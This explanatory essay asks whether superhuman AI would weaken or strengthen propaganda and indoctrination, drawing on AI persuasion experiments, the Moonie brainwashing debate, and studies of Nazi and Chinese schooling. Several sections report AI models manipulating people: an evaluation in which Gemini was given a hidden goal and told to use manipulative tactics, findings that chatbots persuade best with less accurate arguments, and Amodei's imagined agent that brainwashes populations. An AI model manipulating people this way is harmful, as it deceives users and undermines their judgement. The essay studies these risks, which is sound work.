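# Could superhuman AI reduce mass manipulation and indoctrination by religious and political movements?

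## The question and the two arguments

Mass manipulation and indoctrination shape what large numbers of people believe without letting them judge for themselves. Religious movements, political parties and governments have all used them. Schools, courts, churches and the press are supposed to protect the public, but their record is mixed, and some of them have indoctrinated people themselves. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from text and can now discuss almost any subject and change people's minds. Some people expect stronger versions to help the public see through propaganda and cult recruitment. Others expect the same ability to make propaganda cheaper, more personal and harder to notice.

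### Four words for influence

Suppose a student, Jonas, shares a flat with Ruth, who belongs to a small religious movement. Ruth tells him what the movement teaches and why she believes it. This is persuasion, because he can examine her reasons and reject them. It becomes manipulation when she invites him to a free weekend without saying who is running it, or sulks until he agrees to go, because she is then deceiving him or bypassing his judgement. Jonas goes, likes the people and moves into their house, where there are lessons every evening and the others treat doubt as a fault he ought to confess. This is indoctrination, the sustained teaching of a doctrine in a setting that discourages or punishes doubt, and it doesn't require lies. His parents say the movement has brainwashed him, meaning that it has overridden his will and implanted its beliefs. Scholars have long disputed whether any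 group can do that.

Philosophers who write about free will often use "manipulation" to mean something much more drastic than Ruth's sulking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they mean reprogramming most of a person's mind, for instance by brainwashing or radical indoctrination, and they usually think this removes free will. Ordinary manipulation affects only particular decisions or beliefs.

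### Where persuasion ends

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly at Google DeepMind, divides persuasion by AI into rational persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as Ruth does over dinner. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to damage their own decision-making.

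The team concedes that this distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Its example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits to get a client exercising while also shaming the client's body. The team also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The process of manipulation harms a person's autonomy, whatever the outcome. Honest argument can still have a harmful outcome, as when good reasons for a healthier diet lead someone into an eating disorder. On this account, an AI that tricked Jonas into leaving the movement would have wronged him, even if other considerations outweighed the wrong.

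Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. One family of accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager who nags for a phone can be manipulative without hiding anything. Another defines it as trickery, which leaves out peer pressure that creates no false belief. Defining it as pressure covers nagging but misses pure misdirection. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

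Manipulation by chatbots is hard to identify because language models persuade largely by supplying information, and even accurate information may manipulate through the choice of what to include. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a London School of Economics news release, reports that information-packed arguments were the most convincing in a set of experiments on political issues, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. A person can reason carefully about figures even when some of them are false, so a test that checks only whether the person reasoned would classify the conversation as persuasion rather than manipulation.

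It is also hard to measure the effects of manipulation separately from those of honest persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics; in another they did not, and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The researchers call the change they measured "persuasive efficacy", since it may come from honest arguments as well as manipulation.

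### The hopeful argument

1. False beliefs rest partly on missing counterevidence.
2. AI can supply that evidence to anyone, patiently and cheaply.
3. Stronger AI will do so better, so superhuman AI should loosen the hold of propaganda and indoctrination.

ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises experimental support for the idea that evidence matters. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants, conversations with a language model lowered confidence in conspiracy theories and other inaccurate beliefs. The effect was the same whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human, which suggests that the content of the messages caused the drop in confidence.

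Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the CNRS in Paris, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who hold false beliefs about vaccines or elections have all heard the correct version somewhere and rejected it. If they are missing something, then, it would have to be an answer to their own objections. Here Mercier gives the optimists some support. He thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, because a book cannot address every counterargument.

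Some people extend the argument to whole states. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* outlines a plan in which democracies use a lead in AI to defeat censorship in autocracies, until better-educated citizens bring about reform themselves.

All this assumes that the AI people talk to argues for what is true, which nothing in the technology guarantees. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), language models have a strong ability to promote both truth and falsehood. Tom Stafford writes in *Language models are persuasive* that if made-up facts poison the models, people will come to trust them less. That would limit the damage, but an honest chatbot would also lose part of its audience.

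### The worried argument

1. AI lowers the cost of influence tailored to the individual.
2. Movements and rulers have the motive to use it.
3. Stronger AI will do so better, so superhuman AI should strengthen propaganda and indoctrination.

Persuasion has become cheaper, but so far only moderately. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. Cost is only part of the worry. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its tactics during a conversation and can influence someone over a long relationship in steps too small to notice. Human reviewers cannot keep up with the number of conversations.

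Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gives the strongest version of this worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a personal AI agent that learns about someone over years and uses what it learns to shape all of their opinions. He thinks powerful AI of this kind could end up "essentially brainwashing" many or most people into any ideology. "Brainwashing" is a disputed term, and he uses it loosely to mean influence strong enough to keep a population loyal under severe repression. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might do this, followed by democratic governments, other autocracies with large datacentres, and AI companies themselves.

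One objection is that people can learn to resist propaganda or be immunised against it. Amodei replies that such defences will work only if comparably powerful AI supports them. He adds that even a balance of power between states would not help the citizens of an autocracy, who have no powerful AI of their own. One difficulty with his position is that he rules out mass propaganda by a government against its own people but, as The Decoder reports, wants democracies to use superior AI to "win the information war" against autocracies, whose governments would call that propaganda.

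As well as motive and low cost, the worried argument depends on the premise that people will attend to tailored messages and that ordinary caution will not stop those messages from influencing them.

### What "superhuman" covers

"Stronger AI will do so better" can refer to two different kinds of AI. One is AI that beats people at persuading by text, which already exists. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI outdid expert debaters and professional canvassers in short conversations on a set task. The other is AI that exceeds the best humans at every kind of thinking, which nobody has yet shown.

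There is a wide range between the two. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly, so that it includes building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and changing what a whole community considers normal. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI ranks somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, well short of the best human persuaders. Linch gives more weight to the modest effects seen in the world than to the contrived laboratory results, and holds the view with moderate uncertainty.

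An experiment with today's chatbots therefore gives direct evidence about text persuasion. Amodei's agent, which works on a person for years, is an extrapolation, as is the hoped-for superhuman adviser that could talk a whole population out of a state doctrine.

### Epistemic vigilance

Whether messages persuade people depends partly on how easily people are fooled. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans evolved mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. People gain enormously from what others tell them, but others sometimes do better by lying, so listening would stop being useful if people couldn't tell good information from bad. People can be vigilant and still trust each other, just as they can walk through a crowded street without fear because everyone is partly watching where the others are going.

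Some psychologists had drawn the opposite conclusion from experiments. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each with a signal that it was true or false. They thought that people accept a statement first and reject it afterwards, and as they predicted, participants who were distracted during the signal remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that nobody has a reason to care what a Monishna is. When another team used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

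Mercier, one of the co-authors, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he calls it "open vigilance". He claims that people are harder to fool than is commonly thought, and that they more often make the mistake of rejecting what is true than of believing what is false. He also argues that mass persuasion by preachers, politicians or advertisers almost never changes opinions much.

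In the 80,000 Hours interview, from early 2024, Mercier applied this to AI. Floods of machine-written articles do not worry him, since there is already more on any topic than anyone will read. Even brilliant writing must compete for scarce attention, and honest journalists can use the same tools. He thinks personalisation could add the most, but people have little time for it, and an argument made for one person is hard to pass on to friends. As for fakes, people judge a report mainly by who vouches for it. He said he knew little about language models in particular.

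Mercier's case is strongest for leaflets, adverts and articles from strangers. It is weaker for an assistant that people already consult every day, because that assistant has their attention and perhaps their trust. Control of information channels matters too. Mercier thinks Russia's government succeeded less by convincing its people about the invasion of Ukraine than by keeping other media from changing their minds. *Book Review*, from the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, raises an objection about small stakes. It accepts that responding to minor social cues does not make people gullible, but adds that this responsiveness gives manipulators an opening.

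Mercier holds that good arguments change minds, sometimes dramatically, so large effects from AI conversations do not refute him. But the finding that the most persuasive arguments tended to be less accurate challenges his view, because vigilance helps little when a listener cannot quickly check the facts.

### How to read the experiments

Most studies of AI and belief share a basic design. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a claim, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk to the AI or to join a control group that does something else, and ask everyone again at the end. The control group shows how far answers would have moved without the AI, and the effect is the difference between the groups. The meaning of the effect therefore depends on what the control group does. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read one-sided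 information cards, so the effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Without it, they can measure a dozen things and report only the one that gave the result they wanted.

Points and percentages are easy to confuse. If the share of people who believe a claim falls from 40% to 30%, it has fallen by 10 percentage points, or 25% of its starting value. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. He likens that shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. Those percentages are relative, so if a message moved people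 by 7 points, a conversation 41% more effective would move them by about 10.

A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another, and it lets readers compare studies that use different scales:

effect in standard deviations = (average in the AI group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

A shift of 10 points on a question with a standard deviation of 25 is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group then scores higher than about 66% of the control group. On a more divisive question, with a standard deviation of 40, the same shift is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and the average person in the AI group scores higher than about 60% of the control group.

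All these figures come from study participants, who were usually paid. Outside the laboratory, the effect also depends on reach, the share of the intended audience that receives a message and attends to it. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and one person in twenty has one, the average across the public moves by half a point.

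## The Unification Church and the dispute over brainwashing

A residential workshop largely solves the problem of reach, because guests spend whole days with people who want to convert them. In the 1970s the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954, ran such workshops in the United States and Britain. Its Western members were mostly young, middle-class and well educated. They sold flowers on the street for long hours without pay and married partners Moon picked for them, some of whom did not speak their language. Many parents could explain this only as brainwashing. If the parents were right, better evidence would do little to help converts, because they would have lost the ability to weigh it.

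### From Korean War prisoners to Lifton's eight criteria

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Robert Lifton traces the word "brainwashing" to Edward Hunter, an American journalist who translated it from *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), a colloquialism his Chinese informants used after the Communist takeover. The word spread during the Korean War, when captured United Nations personnel made false confessions about germ warfare. Lifton, a US Air Force psychiatrist at the time, helped assess American prisoners on their release. He then spent 17 months in Hong Kong, where he interviewed 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals.

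Lifton calls the Chinese programme "thought reform". Prisoners and students had to confess the evil in their past, and instructors then re-educated them as Communists. He considered it one of the most powerful efforts at human manipulation ever, but rejected the popular picture of an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical method" of controlling minds. The programme combined force with a moral appeal that some people welcomed. His interviews cannot show how often it worked, because he met only people who had left China, and many of the Chinese had left partly because they disliked the programme.

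The book sets out eight features of what Lifton calls "ideological totalism", an extreme ideology held by people inclined to all-or-nothing commitment. He intended the features as a test for any group, whether religious, political or scientific.

- Milieu control: the group controls what members read, hear and say, and tries to control what they tell themselves.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that appear spontaneous, and justify them by a higher purpose.
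- The demand for purity: members divide everything into good and evil and strive for a perfection nobody can reach, so they always feel guilty.
- The cult of confession: members confess again and again, even to things they have not done.
- Sacred science: the group treats its doctrine as both holy and scientifically certain.
- Loading the language: members learn stock phrases that reduce complicated questions to slogans.
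- Doctrine over person: a member whose own experience contradicts the doctrine must conclude that the experience is mistaken.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist. Usually this is a metaphor, and outsiders merely count as lost.

These features describe a setting, not its effect on people. Lifton thought control of the milieu is never absolute and information from outside can disrupt it. Chinese jailers could also lock people in, but Moon's recruiters generally had to rely on guests choosing to stay, which made it possible to count how many did.

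### What Barker counted

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, collected data on the church's members and potential recruits. Her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) began with an invitation from the church, which wanted a scholar to rely on something other than newspapers and a disaffected former member. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that agreeing terms took about two years. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also stayed in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and to control groups of non-members. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists her questionnaire samples as 224 British members, 217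 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

The workshops put real pressure on guests. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of the book for *The Spectator*, Sexton (1984) describes how recruiters smothered guests with false affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information about the church. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

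She followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to Sexton, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study of 104 potential converts, found much the same. Participants took psychological tests during a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined.

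These rates refute the claim that the church had an irresistible technique. Nine in ten guests resisted it, even though they had already accepted an invitation and were probably more open to the church than most people. Its effects were not irreversible either. Barker's later research found that a large majority of the first cohort of children born to members had left too, even after growing up with the doctrine.

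These rates do not rule out manipulation, however, because a church can manipulate people even if it succeeds with only one in ten. One in ten is also a high rate for a decision to give up a career and move into a commune. The rates also don't show whether people joined because of good arguments, pressure or a wish they already had. Barker looked for signs that joiners were unusually suggestible and found none that stood out. On one questionnaire item, about their ideals in life before they met the church, joiners were more likely than other people to say they had wanted "something" but did not know what. She placed the truth "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole" than the brainwashing one.

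### The case for coercive persuasion

Barker's book came out when public fear of cults was high. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by cyanide. Nearly 300 were under 17. Barker (1986) recounts in *Religious Movements* how the press and campaigners then treated very different groups as a single "cult" menace. In a survey of Washington residents two months after the deaths, one in ten said they had heard of a cult that the pollsters had invented, and over a quarter disliked it.

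Psychologists and psychiatrists who wrote about cult membership tended to see it as something done to a victim, while sociologists tended to reject that view. Margaret Singer of the University of California, Berkeley, was the leading figure on the psychologists' side. In her account of coercive persuasion, a group uses ordinary social pressures together, in a planned sequence, on someone who does not know what the group wants. It needs no secret technique. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, which she wrote with the sociologist Richard Ofshe, lists three elements: members accept the group's view of the world, they watch one another and report to the organisation, and the organisation rewards or punishes them psychologically, socially and materially. Together these can make someone "a highly deployable agent". The title refers to Singer and Ofshe's view that newer programmes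 went beyond a person's political opinions and attacked their basic sense of who they were.

Singer led the American Psychological Association task force that produced *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986). The report covered religious cults, psychotherapy cults and commercial courses in self-awareness. In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology declined to accept it, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach, and that the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. The board did not rule out coercive persuasion, though opponents of the brainwashing thesis have sometimes presented its decision as a finding that coercive persuasion does not exist.

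Both camps had weaknesses in their evidence. Supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied heavily on former members, especially those whom deprogrammers had forced out of a group. Barker cites repeated findings that such people condemn their old movement more harshly than those who left on their own, so the choice of sample matters a great deal. In Flo Conway and colleagues' study of 426 former members of various groups, 70% had gone through deprogramming and 44% came from the Unification Church. In Michael Langone's sample of 301, the figures were 13% and 5%, and 60% had left without any intervention. The sociologist Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, adds that therapists competed with gurus for clients and found work as counsellors to "cult victims". Sociologists had ties to the Unification Church, which paid for academic conferences, and Barker was among those who defended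 attending them.

Some scholars still defend a narrower idea of brainwashing. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in 1998 that researchers should study how hard a group makes it to leave. His colleague Stephen Kent also saw brainwashing as a way to keep members rather than recruit them. Barker's count of workshop guests does not test this idea, since most of the pressure would come later. But her other finding, that most people who joined left within two years, does count against a strong version of it. The idea could still apply to a minority who stay for a long time in a closed group, but for them the word "brainwashing" adds little to a plain description of surveillance, punishment and the difficulty of leaving.

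### What families, courts and governments tried

Parents who believed in irresistible mind control had a reason to use force. From the early 1970s some of them hired deprogrammers, who kidnapped adult members and held them until they renounced their faith. Barker reports that deprogrammers sometimes charged tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, and that there were allegations of violence and rape. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of the British anti-cult group FAIR of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist.

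Deprogramming did get some people out. The New York Review of Books tells the story of Chris Edwards, who returned to his parents after seven months in the Unification Church because the deprogrammer Ted Patrick abducted him. But according to Barker, many others went back to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Since most recruits left anyway, some of those who were successfully deprogrammed would have left without being kidnapped. Deprogrammers used Lifton's chapter on the eight criteria, as he noted in a 1989 preface, and cult leaders studied it too. Lifton opposed coercion both in recruiting members and in removing them.

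Conservatorship orders, by which a court would give parents custody of an adult child, were a legal route to the same end. Barker describes constant attempts after Jonestown to pass laws allowing these orders, and says demand for such laws had declined by the mid-1980s. Almost a third of the people in the Washington survey would have accepted forcing cult members to rejoin their families. The proposed laws would have let courts confine adults for a religious choice, based on a psychological theory that the research did not support.

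In the West, voluntary exit counselling largely replaced kidnapping. A counsellor, often a former member, talks with the member about the group and its methods, and the member can end the conversation at any time. Counselling works only if the member agrees to talk, and good figures on its success are lacking. Barker often acted as a go-between for parents and children who could no longer speak to each other, and she judged that this frequently restored some contact. She later founded Inform, a charity that gives families and officials information about minority religions.

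Lawsuits worked best against particular acts. The church sued the *Daily Mail* for libel over an article headlined "They took my son away and then raped his mind" and lost, which Sexton says left it with costs of £750,000. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the Supreme Court of California allowed two former members to sue the church for fraud because, they said, recruiters had hidden the church's identity until the two were too involved to refuse. The court could consider that claim without judging whether the church's beliefs were true. Such cases restrict religious liberty relatively little, but they can be brought only after the harm is done, and they depend on a former member willing to sue.

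Japan has gone much further. In 2022 a man with a grudge against the church killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, and the church's fundraising and links with politicians came under intense scrutiny. In March 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld an order to dissolve the church. On 22 June the Supreme Court rejected the church's final appeal and called dissolution "necessary and unavoidable", as the Kobe Shimbun reported in *Dissolution Order for Former Unification Church Becomes Final* (2026). According to CNA's *Former Unification Church's Solicitation of Large Donations Seriously Harmed the Public Interest* (2026), the court found that the church had pressed for large donations in an organised way for many years, and that dissolving it did not violate religious freedom. Liquidators are still sorting out the church's assets to repay people who made large donations.

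The Japanese case was about money, so the judges did not need to decide whether the church had overridden anyone's will. Dissolution takes away the church's legal status as a religious corporation and its tax advantages, but its followers may still meet and worship. It can allow some victims to be repaid, though only after decades of donations, and it hurts people who did nothing wrong. A current believer told the Shimotsuke Shimbun, in *Dissolution Order for Former Unification Church Finalised* (2026), that the ruling was mortifying and sad. A former member who had left over the donations was relieved.

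### Arguments, friends and the cost of leaving

An AI that only supplies facts could have helped some recruits. Sexton reports Barker's finding that 18% of American members did not realise they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined. A guest could have asked a chatbot who was running the weekend. But practice varied between centres. Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, describes attending a workshop while posing as a casual visitor. The group told her its name at once. She had expected the method to include a lack of food and sleep, but she had plenty of both.

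The church's teaching also contained arguments that an outsider could examine. It drew parallels between biblical and modern history to conclude that a new messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930, and Moon was born there in 1920. An AI could ask a recruit why those parallels count and others do not, much as later chatbots argue with believers in conspiracy theories. This would be useful because, according to Barker (2018) in *The Unification Church*, the religious teaching attracted a considerable number of recruits and possibly mattered to most of them, though people often overlook its appeal.

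But Galanter's comparison suggests that belief alone did not decide who joined. People who joined accepted the church's doctrine no more strongly than those who stayed past the first weekend and then dropped out, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group. The result is tentative because only about nine people in his study joined, but it fits Barker's observation in *Living the Divine Principle* (1978) that contact with the group was often more important than the theology in Britain. Someone with few friends had a reason to stay for the warmth of a workshop even if they doubted the doctrine.

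After joining, members gave up their possessions and careers, largely lost touch with family and old friends, and let the church decide where they lived and whom they married. A member who concluded that Moon was not the messiah could lose a home, a spouse and every close friend at once. Correcting the theology would not replace these, but relatives who stay in touch, a spare room and help finding work would make it easier to act on a doubt.

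Members also need somewhere safe to voice their doubts. Barker found that they discussed things with her they could hardly raise with anyone else, because they saw outsiders as satanic and fellow members might report them to the leaders. A participant in a workshop at Barrytown, New York, described how five guests met secretly in the early hours to smoke and compare notes. After two more days, the participant said, the five openly refused to follow the rule that kept each of them paired with a "buddy". A private conversation with an AI might serve the same purpose, if members could keep their phones and the leaders could not read what was on them.

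## Indoctrination by states in Nazi Germany and China

The Unification Church had to find its recruits one at a time, and it lost most of them. A government can require every child to attend school, choose the textbooks, run the youth organisations and decide what newspapers and broadcasters may report. A government that does all of this at once has close to a monopoly on information, which is Lifton's milieu control on the scale of a country. Nazi Germany came close to this for twelve years. China's control is looser, because anyone with a little money can get round its internet censorship. Economists have measured the effects of indoctrination in both countries.

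### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazis rewrote the whole school curriculum to teach children that race was all-important and that Jews were inferior. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its training handbook were about racial ideology. Books, films and radio repeated the message.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examined whether the effects of Nazi indoctrination lasted. It used a national survey of Germans' attitudes toward Jews, conducted in 1996 and again in 2006, which covered 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Seven questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7, covered topics such as equal rights and how respondents would feel about a Jewish neighbour. People counted as "committed" antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether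 Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4% of the sample met this test.

About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s, even though antisemitism mostly declined from one generation to the next. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in this cohort than among everyone else, from a base of 3.6%. The cohort's average score across all seven questions was 0.35 points higher, or about 0.3 standard deviations. A moderate shift like this in the average can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme.

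People born in the 1920s had also gone through Nazi schools and youth groups, and their average score was higher too. Among them, only the women were more likely than others of their sex to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men died in the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. They support this by showing that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

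The youngest people in the 1930s cohort raise a harder problem, because they did nearly all their schooling after the war. Someone born in 1939 was six when it ended. The researchers reply that children favour their own group before they start school, and they cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, a Hitler Youth leader who recalled nationalist instruction at five and six. But these children also lived through bombing and defeat, and many lost their fathers. Comparing birth decades cannot separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of propaganda.

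Differences between districts strengthen the case. From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran in national elections, and in some districts they won more than 40% of the vote. About a century later, a little over 2% of people were committed antisemites in the third of districts where these parties had done worst between 1890 and 1912, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. Part of that gap is unrelated to the Nazis, since prejudice can persist in a town for generations.

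But Nazi rule also widened the gap. The researchers estimate that belonging to the 1930s cohort added about 4 percentage points to a person's chance of being a committed antisemite in towns where the old parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had won 10%. Indoctrination worked in both kinds of town, but about twice as well where it confirmed an existing prejudice. Bombing or defeat seem unlikely to explain that pattern. Voth told *The Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination has to be "compatible to something people already believe" (Sokol, 2015).

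The researchers also found that the cohort was no more antisemitic in places with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. They conclude that schools and youth organisations were responsible for most of the indoctrination. The evidence for this is indirect, because every child had to attend school and so there are no unschooled children to compare them with.

These findings limit Mercier's claim that mass persuasion almost never changes opinions much. The importance of existing prejudice fits his view, but the lasting change in people who were children at the time counts against it, even though nine in ten of them did not become committed antisemites.

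### The same radio under two governments

Radio may have had no extra effect on children's later beliefs, but it did affect how their parents voted. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared support for the Nazis in areas with and without access to radio. While Germany was still a democracy, the government introduced political news in its own favour, and the growth of Nazi popularity slowed in areas that could receive it. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio began to broadcast for the Nazis and helped them in the campaign for that March's election, the last competitive one.

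The equipment and most of the listeners stayed the same, but different people now chose the programmes. Radio let one speaker reach millions of people who could not answer back, and its influence went to whoever controlled the studio. The democratic government had also broadcast in its own favour, so the earlier success was not a victory of truth over propaganda. By using state radio to defend itself, that government built up a channel that its enemies could take over intact. The same danger applies to a chatbot whose rules a government can set.

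The March election was far from free, and the Nazis were already arresting and beating their opponents. But this violence was not confined to areas with radio, so it does not account for the finding about radio. That finding is also consistent with the study of the 1930s cohort, because a broadcast can win votes within weeks without forming beliefs that last for sixty years.

### A new textbook in China

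China allows a cleaner test of schooling because its provinces adopted the Communist Party's new high school politics curriculum, with new textbooks, in different years between 2004 and 2010. The Ministry of Education wanted schools to "form in students a correct worldview", and one textbook author called the material "spiritual material". The new lessons emphasised that the government obeys the law, that China has its own socialist form of democracy, and that its economy has followed its own path.

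*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Within a province, students who started high school the year before the switch to new textbooks used the old ones for all three years, while those who started a year later used the new ones.

Suppose one province switched in 2008 and its neighbour in 2010. If pupils who started in 2008 trust officials more than those who started in 2007, but only in the first province, the new books are the likely cause. This comparison, which economists call "difference in differences", accounts for lasting differences between provinces and for changes that affect young people across the country. Each province waited to switch until it had trained its teachers, so the timing was not random, and the researchers also allowed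 for separate trends in each province. To check that students had used the expected books, the researchers showed them textbook covers, and nearly 95% picked the right one.

Students who had studied the new curriculum trusted officials more, thought them more public-spirited, and considered bribery less common and less effective. They saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets. The government had wanted all these changes. But the new textbooks did not clearly strengthen a national identity that included ethnic minorities, and students' views on the environment moved in the opposite direction to the one the government intended. The researchers suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted.

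Cantoni and colleagues worded their questions so that they did not resemble an exam, which made students less likely to simply repeat what they had learned. Recitation also seems unlikely to explain the results because students reciting the textbook would have given the approved answer on the environment as well. Behaviour changed less than opinion. Students taught from the new books were less likely to own stocks and bonds, consistent with their doubts about markets, but they were not clearly more or less active in politics, in which they had few opportunities to take part.

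The students knew that the party writes textbooks for political purposes, and they could find other views online, but the books still influenced them. A government can therefore influence students without a complete monopoly on information, though it does need their attention, which the university entrance exam guaranteed. Whether such lessons count as indoctrination depends on how teachers treat a pupil who doubts the book, but an exam that rewards approved answers discourages doubt at least a little.

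The study covers only one elite university. It also compares two official curricula, so it measures the added effect of the party's new textbooks, not the total effect of a party education, which could be much larger.

### Free access to an uncensored internet

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested whether removing censorship changes minds quickly, as it should if censorship works by keeping facts from people who want them. The study involved 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*. The researchers followed students who already paid for software to bypass it as a comparison group, and randomly assigned the rest to one of four groups.

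| Group | Free access | Encouraged to read foreign news | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 185 |
| Encouragement only | No | Yes | 328 |
| Access only | Yes | No | 313 |
| Access and encouragement | Yes | Yes | 650 |
| Existing users, not randomised | Already had it | No | 331 |

Access meant an 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market for opening blocked websites, which was worth $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked websites and showed how foreign and Chinese media report sensitive events differently. For the next two, they could enter four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for a correct answer, and the answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. The "encouragement only" group received the same material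 but could not open the blocked sites. Its members later answered the surveys much like the control group, so encouragement alone did not change what students reported.

Only 55% of students who received free access alone activated it, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Students who used the access regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, led by Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them often visited foreign news sites. The researchers could not see what students read on social media, but time on foreign sites did not rise when sensitive news broke.

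Encouragement raised the share who activated the tool by 14 percentage points. The newsletters had little effect on reading, but the quizzes increased it, and students who had activated the tool were soon spending 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. They kept reading after the quizzes ended in March 2016. Over the following year, the encouraged group spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than the group with access alone, even counting everyone who never activated the tool as zero. For comparison, the newspaper's paying American subscribers averaged only about 13 minutes. In the week that reporters published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, the encouraged students' reading rose by 157%.

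The final survey took place in April 2017, more than a year after the last quiz. On seven questions about recent news that China's media had not reported, encouraged students with access answered about 0.9 more correctly. They did no better on news those media had covered. On a scale from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than that of students who had not read foreign news. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% that year, about 0.9 percentage points less than other students did. About 21% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

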